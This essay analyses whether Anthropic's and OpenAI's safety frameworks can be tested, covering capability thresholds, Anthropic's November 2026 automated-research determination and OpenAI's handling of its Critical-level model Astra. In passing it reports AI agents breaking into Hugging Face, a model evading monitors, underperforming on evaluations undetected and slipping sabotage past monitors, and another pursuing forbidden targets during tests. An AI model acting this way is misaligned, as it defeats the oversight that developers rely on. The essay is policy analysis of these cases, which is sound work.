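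The *acceleration* condition covers that case. For it to be met, Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, and automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of that doubling. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use 3 times as much computing power and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. At double the rate, they would make two years of progress in one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

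These gains multiply, so a year at *r* times the normal rate yields a gain of 9 to the power of *r*. Doubling the rate therefore yields a gain of 81 times, while a gain of 18 times would be only about 1.3 times the normal rate. Anthropic also warns against confusing a doubled rate of progress with doubled productivity among its researchers, because doubling what goes into research does not necessarily double what comes out. Reports from engineers that they finish twice as much work with AI therefore do not show that the company has reached the threshold.

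How far a model appears to have advanced can also depend on the measurement used. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent on a test of whether a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, while Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, a clear jump. On Anthropic's general index of capabilities, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of ordinary progress. He suspects that the index understates Model 2 because Anthropic built the model for specialized work.

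### The wording changes

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's framework, which took effect on 2 April, already included both conditions, the example, and the warning about productivity. By July, Anthropic had changed the acceleration condition in two places.

| Part of the condition | April 2026 (version 3.1) | July 2026 (version 3.4) |
|---|---|---|
| What progress must double | The rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions | Both that rate and the fastest rate it has observed without them over at least three model generations |
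| What happens if the trend continues | It "could" lead to even greater acceleration | It "seems likely" to do so |

Both changes make the threshold harder to reach. Suppose Anthropic expected its index to rise by 10 points a year without AI's help, and the fastest sustained rise it had seen without such help was 14 points a year. A rise of 20 points a year would have been enough under the April wording, but the July wording would require 28. If the fastest observed rise had been only 8, the requirement would have stayed at 20, because the second baseline can raise the requirement but not lower it.

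There is a good argument for adding the second baseline. A company can look up how fast its models improved in the past, but nobody can observe how fast AI would have progressed without help from AI. The second baseline also guards against a false alarm when researchers have an unusually good year. *Overview*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, reports that the capability trend had sped up by between 1.86 and 4.3 times, depending on where one places the bend in the curve. Anthropic attributed this to advances by human researchers and found that the model had not crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than ever before. The April wording already required AI to be a plausible cause of the doubling, but "plausible" is a low standard, and a burst of human ideas might have met it by mistake.

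However, Anthropic also decides which past progress counts as human. If it makes the debatable judgment that its researchers were responsible for a fast period, it can exclude that period as evidence of automation and also use it as the record that later progress must double to cross the threshold. The July wording has a mixed result on the test for ad hoc changes, because it adds an observable quantity but narrows the range of events that would trigger the threshold. Mowshowitz found the new wording "harder to parse but fine".

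### The determination of November 2026

Anthropic's August Risk Report covered events up to 15 July, a week after the new wording took effect. Anthropic put the acceleration in that report at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which reviewed the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not.

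In Anthropic's example, the threshold factor of 2 corresponds to an 81-fold yearly gain, and a factor of 1.97 would correspond to a gain of about 76-fold. No one can measure AI progress precisely enough to distinguish the two. Estimates for Mythos Preview ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, a range many times wider than the gap between 1.97 and 2. So two people with the same data could honestly disagree about whether Anthropic had met the acceleration condition, even though the condition contains a number.

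Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and Zinner compared three versions of its prospectus. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened to it, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it told investors in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner, the determination was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models.

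Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2 one day earlier (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). It wrote in the system card that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers. METR (2026), which had tested the model in September, also thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

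The two statements can both be true. Anthropic was assessing one model in the system card and forecasting the company's pace in the prospectus. Its policy allows it to declare the threshold met based on expectation alone, with good reason. Researchers have already done the work behind a new model by the time its benchmark scores come out, so a company that waited for the scores would learn of an acceleration too late.

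Outsiders nevertheless disagreed about what had happened. The day after the filing, Mowshowitz objected to the finding on Mythos 5.2, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate may concern the speed of research rather than the rate at which capabilities improve. If so, it would not settle the matter under Anthropic's definition. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, was estimating how likely Anthropic was to formally declare by May 2027 that a model had crossed one of its next thresholds. It treated the filing as a strong sign that Anthropic would do so, but did not count the filing itself as a declaration.

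### Did the threshold work?

Under its policy, Anthropic has several plans for this threshold:

- carry out ambitious research on protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers
- keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, including suspicious behavior by employees or by AI systems
- examine its models' tendencies systematically, partly by studying their internal workings
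- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programs combined
- publish Risk Reports on all of this, with review by at least one outside expert.

None of these plans sets a deadline counted from the date of the determination. Anthropic wrote in the filing that it was evaluating the implications and that further reports would follow. Zinner checked the company's news and policy pages two days later and found no separate announcement.

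Anthropic must obtain a full outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the automated-research threshold. In November, it concluded that it had met the threshold as a company but that its newest model had not. If no particular model has crossed the threshold, Anthropic could argue that the review requirement does not yet apply. In its next Risk Report, due by about mid-February 2027, Anthropic must discuss whether it believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds.

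On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also reported a delay in training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that AI companies need to slow down at this stage, and that the law should set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. The pause is weak evidence that the threshold changed what Anthropic did, because a pause is not among the company's plans for the threshold, and its policy requires delay only in special circumstances, such as a clear lead over competitors.

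Anthropic made the threshold harder to reach in July, when its measurements were already close to it, but declared it met four months later in a document meant to attract investors. It relied on the word "expect" when it could have waited for clearer observations. This is evidence against the view that a company will always find a reason not to declare its own threshold crossed. Mowshowitz predicted in August that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, the company would modify the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. Anthropic has not done this since the November declaration.

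The determination is much less satisfactory as a claim that others can test. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. According to Zinner, METR listed forecasts for future models among the material that Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from discussing. If progress turns out not to double, Anthropic can reply that it reported its expectation honestly. It could have made the claim refutable by publishing a forecast, such as the scores it expected on its capability index by a certain date with and without AI's help.

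### Thresholds with numbers

Other companies have tried to avoid these arguments by using a test score as the threshold. xAI's framework of August 2025 allowed deployment only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about dangerous subjects such as biological weapons. For the risk of losing control of an AI system, it required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that measures whether models lie under pressure. Magic, a company that builds coding models, said in its 2024 policy that it would introduce a full set of dangerous-capability tests once its models scored above 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems.

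Thresholds of this kind meet Popper's demand well. If xAI had deployed a model that answered 3 in 20 restricted queries, it would have broken its own rule, and anyone with the same queries could have shown this without a panel to decide what "significantly" means.

But a precise score may be a poor measure of danger. A model that lies in 49 percent of the MASK scenarios would satisfy xAI's rule, but that result hardly seems reassuring about the risk of losing control of it. What an answer rate of 1 in 20 means for safety depends on which queries are in the test, since refusing 95 simple questions would not make up for answering the 5 most dangerous ones. Attackers can also repeat their attempts. If each attempt independently had a 5 percent chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64 percent chance of getting at least one.

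A company that knows the score a numerical threshold requires can also train its model to reach that score without making the model much safer. This is easier to expose than a company reinterpreting a verbal threshold after the test, because outsiders can write new questions and see whether the model does as well on them.

Magic used its number more sensibly, as the point at which the company had to start looking for danger in earnest rather than as a measure of danger. Skill at programming puzzles is not dangerous in itself, and several companies' models passed 50 percent in early 2025 without causing a catastrophe. A crude number can still be used to trigger testing if models reach it early enough, because a false alarm leads only to some extra testing.

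A company could therefore combine the two kinds of threshold, keeping the verbal description to describe what it fears and using a published score to decide when it must investigate and report its findings. It could still reach the wrong conclusion, but it could not avoid the investigation by deciding that nothing significant had happened.

### When doubt is enough

A company can also leave a threshold vague but require stricter safeguards when it is unclear whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic did this for several years. It grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter measures at each higher level. Under the policy in force in April 2025, Anthropic could keep a model under the basic ASL-2 measures only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A model that might have crossed one needed the stronger ASL-3 measures, even if nobody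 had shown that it had.

Anthropic applied the rule on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, including filters to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and stronger security against theft of the model's weights. The company had not determined that the model had crossed the weapons threshold. It said it was acting as a precaution because it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model.

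The rule makes a large difference in uncertain cases. Suppose that after all the tests, the company's experts think there is a 30 percent chance that a model has crossed a threshold. The company does nothing if it only has to act after finding that the model has crossed, but it acts if it first has to rule a crossing out. Under the second rule, two readers who disagree about "significantly help" may both accept that their disagreement is a reason for safeguards. Weak tests also favor caution under that rule, whereas under the first a company could benefit from testing badly.

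Critics therefore get a good part of what they want, but someone still has to decide how much doubt is enough, and "sufficiently far away" is no more precise than "significantly help". Anthropic also had to apply the rule one level higher, and announced that it had "ruled out" that Opus 4 needed ASL-4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company's policy at the time did not publicly define ASL-4. Anthropic replied that its levels now referred to increasingly strict safety measures. Without a definition, readers could not easily check what the company had ruled out.

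The rule also becomes more demanding as tests get weaker. If no available test can put an upper limit on what a model can do, a company can hardly ever rule out a dangerous ability, and every new model will trigger the next level of safeguards. That may be the right result for the most dangerous abilities. But safeguards such as filters block some biologists with legitimate questions as well as attackers, and a company that faces this problem with every release will be tempted to soften the rule.

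Anthropic now plans to keep protections at least as strong as the ASL-3 ones for the lower weapons threshold, so it no longer matters much whether a particular model has crossed it. For the automated-research threshold to apply, Anthropic now has to "determine" that one of the conditions holds. It called its negative finding on Mythos 5.2 uncertain, but the uncertainty had no further consequence. Under a rule like that of 2025, it might have been enough to trigger safeguards. OpenAI took the more cautious approach in August, when it slowed the release of its model Astra because, as Axios reported, it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

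A company could make the rule refutable by saying how sure it must be that a model has not crossed the threshold. For instance, it could promise to apply the stronger safeguards unless its own experts and an outside group both put the chance of a crossing below 5 percent, and to publish both estimates. The estimates might be wrong, but everyone would know whether they had triggered the rule. Outsiders could then ask whether the safeguards were in place and effective, without first having to prove that the model was dangerous.

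## Required responses: "sufficient" safeguards and orders to halt

Once a company determines that a model has crossed a threshold, it must respond. Under OpenAI's framework, the company must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the Critical level, it must also halt development until it has worked out what adequate safeguards would be. Astra, released in September 2026, was the first OpenAI model to which the order to halt could apply.

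### How OpenAI decides that safeguards are enough

Under OpenAI's procedure, staff list the plausible ways a planned release could lead to severe harm and choose safeguards against each. For every safeguard, they choose a way to measure how well it works and an "efficacy threshold", the result it has to reach. They put all this into a Safeguards Report, along with an assessment of the remaining risk and any notable weaknesses in the evidence.

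The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. It considers how capable the model is, how the harm could come about, how well the safeguards work, and how much risk other companies' models already pose. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

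The efficacy thresholds come closest to what Popper asked for. Suppose staff worry that criminals could trick a model into planning an attack on a power grid. They might decide in advance that the model's refusals are good enough only if five experts fail to get around them in 200 hours. If the experts succeeded after 50 hours, the refusals would have failed the test. But OpenAI gives no such figures in its framework, so a reader cannot tell whether a safeguard missed its threshold or whether the company changed the threshold afterwards.

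Missing one target would not by itself show that OpenAI's safeguards are insufficient, because the company regards a path to harm as covered if "one or more" claims about its safeguards deal with it sufficiently. Such a claim might be that users cannot get dangerous help from the model, or that monitors will stop those who do. OpenAI does list a few results that would count against a model. For example, an attempt to escape its container, the closed environment it runs in, would be evidence against the claim that the model reliably follows instructions. But the company could accept that evidence and rely on its monitors.

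Using several layers of safeguards is sound engineering, but someone still has to specify how much risk may get through all of them. Suppose refusals stop 90 percent of attacks and monitoring stops 90 percent of the rest, so that 1 attack in 100 succeeds. If monitoring stopped only 70 percent, 3 in 100 would succeed. OpenAI's framework gives no way to tell whether 3 in 100 is too many.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly complains that sufficiently minimizing the risk "sounds necessary and sufficient for any dangerous capability level". OpenAI uses this wording about minimizing risk for both High and Critical models, so the wording does not specify how much stronger the safeguards for a Critical model have to be.

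### Anthropic's "strong argument"

Anthropic's standard for sufficiency is a "strong argument" that a danger is under control, and the company's own leaders judge whether its risk assessment is adequate. The phrase itself does not specify any test result that would make an argument too weak.

A strong argument can have a false conclusion. Engineers might argue from the best available data that a bridge will hold, and it might still collapse from a flaw in the steel that nobody knew how to detect. Similarly, an attack using an Anthropic model would not by itself show that the company's argument was weak. OpenAI's phrase is about the risk itself, so an attack would count against it more directly.

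On the other hand, critics can point out a false premise or a missing danger in a published argument without waiting for any harm, as METR did with Anthropic's earlier argument about automated research. Events are less likely to refute Anthropic's standard than OpenAI's, but readers have more to criticize, at least where Anthropic does not redact its reasoning. A weak argument would not necessarily breach Anthropic's policy, since much of the policy consists of plans and of recommendations that the company won't commit to alone.

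### The order to halt

OpenAI's 2025 framework is stricter about models that reach the Critical level. The company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet "a Critical standard". It must also have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

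The order to halt is sensible because it should prevent a company from rushing out a standard to fit the safeguards it already has. In April 2025, OpenAI could list the security practices it required for High models and give examples of suitable safeguards, but it had no equivalent list for Critical models. It promised to stop and write one if the need arose. However, OpenAI only has to specify the standard to end the halt. The separate requirement for sufficient safeguards covers whether it has put good ones in place.

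Sixteen months later, OpenAI had to apply these provisions to Astra.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models; OpenAI later pauses some training for two weeks |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and pauses Astra work that does not meet stricter controls |
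| 18 August | OpenAI discloses the two-week pause, keeps its largest planned training run on hold, and announces a rewrite of the framework |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| 1 September | OpenAI confirms that Astra is Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra |

OpenAI did not use the vagueness of the threshold to avoid the Critical label. In one test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra had to break into a widely used browser by finding flaws that nobody knew about, without hints from experts. It succeeded after 29 hours against a version that turned out to lack some protections, and after another 12 hours against the official version. But Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges that Irregular calls "Elite".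 Since the Critical threshold refers to "hardened" systems, OpenAI could have cited Irregular's results to argue that Astra had not reached it.

### What caused the pause

Reporters linked the slowdown to the framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development of Astra until it had the right safeguards. In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Forlini (2026) wrote that the framework had committed the company to pausing once a model reached the threshold. Forlini also reported on 18 August that OpenAI had determined that Astra was Critical, but in its own post that day the company said only that it might be.

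The order of events suggests that the Hugging Face incident was at least as important. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. By then it had already begun to slow down. Immediately after the incident, it had paused work in its research clusters that let frontier models execute code or use tools with internet access, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Axios also reported that OpenAI employees had told a security conference earlier that week that the company was slowing its testing while it improved security.

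The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for doing tasks well, on models intended for release. In its 18 August post, OpenAI gave both the incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. On 1 September, it described the pause more simply, saying it had used two weeks after the incident to harden its training infrastructure. Forlini reported that OpenAI told reporters its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but that remark may not apply to the pause.

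Other measures are better evidence that the framework changed what OpenAI did. After the finding on Astra, the company paused the Astra work that did not meet its new controls and delayed the model's release. It also extended its monitoring from training and evaluations to every use of Astra with tools. The two-week pause is weak evidence, because the incident gave OpenAI a strong reason to stop and it might well have done so without a framework.

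### The evidence for "sufficient"

On 1 September, OpenAI published some of the results behind its judgment that Astra's safeguards were sufficient. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests that got through fell from 41 percent to 8.5 percent.

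This is a large improvement, but OpenAI had not published a refusal rate below which it would delay Astra's release, so outsiders cannot tell whether 85 or 70 percent would have done so. The comparison may also overstate the improvement. OpenAI explains in the system card that its fixed sets of jailbreak prompts were designed to defeat earlier models, so those models were expected to do badly. If the 91.5 percent comes from such a set, part of the gap is due to the choice of prompts.

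A model that blocks more of attackers' requests also does not necessarily pose less risk. If an attacker who got past the refusals could do five times as much damage with Astra as with Sol, cutting successful requests to a fifth would leave the expected damage unchanged.

OpenAI also tested whether the models would misbehave on their own, by giving them very hard hacking tasks and placing tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. With its usual safeguards off, Sol went after these targets in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. A score of zero leaves some doubt, since a model that misbehaves 3 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of passing 100 tests without an incident. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

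OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working, is less likely to contain incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past the company's internal monitors.

This result bears on a check that OpenAI's framework gave in 2025 as an example for High models. People play the part of a hostile AI agent to ensure that monitors catch harmful behavior with "a high recall rate", meaning that they miss little of it. The framework gives no figure for that rate, so OpenAI could treat Astra's evasions as a worrying trend without having to call them a failure. OpenAI replied that it had instructed the model to evade the monitors, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break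 safety restrictions in the first place. This reply is reasonable, but it means that good behavior can make up for weaker monitoring, and OpenAI has not said how much better a model must behave to offset a given weakness in monitoring.

The case for Astra's safety also relies heavily on how well OpenAI vets users, which refusal tests cannot measure. In its standard form, Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests to create a proof-of-concept exploit, a working demonstration that attackers could use a flaw. It completed 92 percent for users with Daybreak Blue access, which OpenAI reserves for vetted security defenders.

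Outside testing gave some support to OpenAI's conclusion. Four private companies tried to break Astra's safeguards, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company added defenses against them. These results make it quite credible that Astra was better protected than Sol, but the framework required sufficient protection, and no published figure defined how much was sufficient.

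### Did OpenAI halt?

There is a good case that OpenAI kept its promise. In August it specified stricter controls for Astra, including isolated test environments, encryption of the model's weights and limits on network access. It stopped work that did not comply and let that work resume once it did. The framework calls for a halt only until the company has specified a Critical standard, and does not require the company to publish that standard. OpenAI also acted when it only suspected that Astra was Critical, 25 days before formally confirming it.

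Critics could reply that the order was to "halt further development", but OpenAI halted only part of it. Some Astra training and evaluations continued in August because they met the new requirements. OpenAI restarted the large run for future versions of Astra four days before it announced that Astra was Critical, while the framework still had no Critical standard. In its 18 August post, OpenAI wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements over the previous weeks. On this view, the company worked out its standard while development continued, which the order was meant to prevent.

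The wording does not settle which side is right. "Specified" could mean written in an internal document or announced to the public. "Further development" could cover all work on Astra, or leave out safety tests and small training runs. A "Critical standard" could be any set of controls OpenAI chooses for a Critical model. The order reads like a firm rule, but OpenAI lists it in a column headed "safeguard guidelines".

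It is also unclear when the order takes effect. If it applies as soon as a model has Critical abilities, it probably applied to Astra for much of August, since Astra is unlikely to have gained all those abilities on the day of the announcement. If it applies only after a model is determined to be Critical, it may never have had any practical effect. OpenAI announced on the same day that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient, so there was no publicly recorded period in which Astra was officially Critical without sufficient safeguards.

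A dated internal document showing that OpenAI had specified a Critical standard by early August would strengthen its case, and the lack of one would strengthen the critics'. But someone with access to every file would still have to decide whether a partial pause counts as a halt, because the framework did not define the term and no document about Astra can supply that definition. The public record therefore does not show whether OpenAI kept or broke its promise.

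The order does, however, rule out ignoring the problem altogether. If OpenAI had declared Astra Critical and then trained it for another month without specifying any new controls, it would have breached the order on any reasonable reading. Most readers would expect the word "halt" to rule out much more.

OpenAI has since written a much firmer instruction to stop. Under the monitoring procedure it described on 18 August, a likely violation of a critical security boundary triggers an alert to the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Because there is a deadline and doubt is a reason to stop, anyone with the logs could check whether the teams had followed the instruction, but outsiders do not have the logs.

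### The missing standard

OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. That was clear enough to test, and it proved wrong, because the April 2025 version was still in force when OpenAI released Astra, its first Critical model. This was not a breach, since OpenAI had stated an expectation, not a promise. But the update would have been the obvious place to publish a Critical standard, and without it OpenAI had to judge Astra against one the public had never seen.

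OpenAI's post of 1 September comes closest to a published standard. OpenAI wrote that safeguards for a model like Astra must "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or attacking hardened targets from start to finish. The safeguards must also be able to "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions that the model takes on its own. These requirements are more specific than "sufficiently minimize", but OpenAI did not specify how robust or how rapid the safeguards must be. It published the requirements four days after restarting the large run, in the same post in which it declared Astra's safeguards sufficient.

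OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by early December. In late September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company wrote that it was working on a framework to codify such practices, but it is unclear whether this is the promised rewrite. The posts from 7 October to 9 November listed on OpenAI's *Safety* page do not include a new version. On 18 November the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers safeguards in research, internal use and public release but organizes them by stage of development rather than by capability threshold.

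The September proposal would have been a useful addition to the order to halt. If OpenAI had adopted it a month earlier and promised to publish a summary of each document, outsiders could have checked whether one existed before the company restarted the large run on 28 August, though they might still have disagreed about its quality.

### Anthropic's pause in November

Anthropic, too, had promised to pause training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but Axios reports that it withdrew this commitment in February 2026. In its revised policy, Anthropic warns that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe". On 30 November 2026, the company announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

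No clause appears to have required this pause. Anthropic's plans for the automated-research threshold do not include a pause, and its policy requires delay only in special circumstances.

The pause may have been wise, and it is some evidence that Anthropic's leaders will give up revenue when they are worried. But we can learn little about the framework from it. A company that obeys its framework even when this is expensive would pause if a new model frightened its leaders, and so would a company that obeys only when its leaders already agree. Telling them apart would require seeing what each did when its leaders wanted to release a model and a clause forbade it.

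Ending a voluntary pause also does not in itself breach a commitment. If Anthropic resumed general releases the following week with no new safeguards, critics could call this reckless or hypocritical, but they could call it a breach only if some other clause applied.

If the pause was necessary, it counts slightly against the framework, because a policy meant to limit severe risks did not require a step that Anthropic thought was needed to limit them. Anthropic could answer that no policy can cover everything, and that this one leaves room for judgment so that its leaders can be more careful than the text requires. They were more careful in this case, but the same discretion would also let leaders be less careful.

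## Discretion and competitor clauses: how much the texts leave open

A company could use the same kind of discretion to be less careful than the public expects. Whether that would break a promise depends on who is allowed to overrule whom, and on what the company has promised to do when its rivals are careless.

### Who may decide otherwise

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, a few senior people have the last word on most decisions.

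| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who advises? | The Safety Advisory Group | In-house experts, who draft the Risk Report, and other staff, who comment on it |
| Who decides? | The chief executive or a designee | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| What does the board do? | Oversees decisions and may reverse them | Usually learns of the decision afterwards |
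| Who settles unclear cases? | The Safety Advisory Group, on whether the framework covers a model | The Responsible Scaling Officer, on what the policy means and how it applies |
| Who changes the text? | Leadership, on the group's recommendation | The board, on a proposal from the two deciders |

OpenAI states explicitly that its leadership can decide without the Safety Advisory Group, which cannot "filibuster", or block a decision by delaying it. Leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs.

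Leaders can reasonably have the right to overrule their advisers, because every organization needs someone to make the final decision. Refutability depends on whether anyone can see when they have used that right. Suppose the group found a High model's safeguards insufficient and the chief executive released the model anyway. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until the risks are sufficiently minimized, so the group's finding would be good evidence of a breach. But the chief executive could reply that he or she had weighed the same evidence differently, as the framework allows.

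The public might never learn that leadership overruled the group. OpenAI promises to record the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendation. For major releases, the company promises to publish its own reasons for going ahead, but not what the group recommended. If it also promised to publish every recommendation that leadership overruled, outsiders would know when this had happened, and leadership would keep all its powers.

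Leadership also controls the resources for carrying out the framework. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The framework sets no minimum staff or budget, so disbanding the team would not by itself clearly breach it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer carries out the policy, proposes changes to it and makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The officer could therefore decide whether Anthropic's November determination triggers an outside review. If the officer reads the rule as applying only to individual models, that interpretation applies until someone overrules it.

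Anthropic may also depart from the safeguards it describes in a Risk Report, provided it tracks and reports any noteworthy deviations, usually in the next report. Dropping a safeguard would therefore not in itself be a breach, though hiding a noteworthy change would be. Outsiders can criticize the changes that are reported, but they may not learn of them until months later.

Google DeepMind also relies largely on its own judgment, as the newsletter Frontier Risk complained.

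### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's competitor clause concerns marginal risk, the risk that one company's model adds to what the world already faces. If a rival releases a dangerous model with poor safeguards, attackers can use that one, so OpenAI's safeguards will prevent less harm. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area if it meets four conditions.

OpenAI must be able to "rigorously confirm" that another developer has a system with High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards. If the rival's model is public, outsiders can check much of this. One demonstration that the model gives a novice meaningful help with a known weapon would show that it meets the capability condition, and testers could try the same jailbreaks on both companies' models to compare their safeguards. But the clause also covers unreleased systems, which outsiders could not test.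 Outsiders could not tell how rigorous OpenAI had been either, because it does not commit to publishing its evidence about the rival's capabilities.

OpenAI must also assess that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". Outsiders cannot measure that risk. Because the condition concerns OpenAI's assessment, an honest but mistaken one would satisfy it.

A standard of this kind can also fail when many companies use it. Suppose a careless developer's model adds 10 units of risk and ten careful developers add 1 unit each, for a total of 20. If one careful developer relaxes its safeguards and its share rises from 1 to 3, the total rises to 22. The developer might consider this 10 percent increase too small to be meaningful. If the other nine then do the same one at a time, the last raises the total from 38 to 40, an increase of only about 5 percent. Total risk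 has then doubled, although each developer could argue more easily than the one before that its own increase was too small to be meaningful.

The third condition is a public acknowledgment. Outsiders can easily check for one, but if OpenAI lowered its requirements without an announcement, they would have few published figures from which to detect the change. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any such adjustment, but that is only weak evidence that it has made none.

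Finally, OpenAI must keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's and share information to validate this, but it does not specify with whom. Outsiders could compare how well the two companies' public models refuse dangerous requests, but they could see little of how each company guards its weights or monitors its models internally. If each company were better at a different safeguard, someone would have to decide which mattered more. This condition alone would also let OpenAI weaken its safeguards almost to the rival's level, for example from stopping 95 percent of attacks to stopping 51 percent if the rival's stopped 50 percent.

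OpenAI may not need the competitor clause to accept weaker safeguards. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it already considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, and none of the four conditions applies to that judgment. If a rival released a badly protected model, the group could decide that the baseline risk had risen and that somewhat weaker safeguards were now sufficient, without formally adjusting the requirement. OpenAI's published reasons for the release might mention the rival, but the company would not have to confirm anything rigorously or keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. A breach of the competitor clause is therefore very hard to prove, because OpenAI can get much the same result without invoking it.

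The *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI's separate document for California and European law, bars the company from deploying a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and it makes no exception for what rivals do. OpenAI still judges what is acceptable, but it commits to recording why it accepts a risk, including foreseeable conditions under which its justification "may no longer hold". This is close to Popper's demand for criteria laid down beforehand. If OpenAI published the conditions, outsiders could watch for them.

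### Anthropic's three scenarios

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. Since then, its duty to delay has depended on its rivals. An appendix to the policy describes three scenarios.

| Scenario | When it applies | What Anthropic must do | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, with "clear evidence" that no competitor soon will | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it believes it has a significant lead | Rivals' public models, but not their unreleased ones or their plans |
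| Competitors have strong safety measures | "Strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument for its safety | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can | Rivals' published safety reports, but not the evidence they withhold |
| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a "significant effort" to match it, without necessarily delaying | The rival's safeguard if announced, but seldom its cost to Anthropic |

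Both scenarios that can require a delay depend on evidence about every relevant competitor, which is a demanding standard. Suppose Anthropic has four serious competitors and is 90 percent sure that any given one will not soon have a highly capable model. If these chances are independent, Anthropic can be only about 66 percent sure that none will. That is hardly clear evidence, so the duty to delay would not apply even though Anthropic was probably in the lead.

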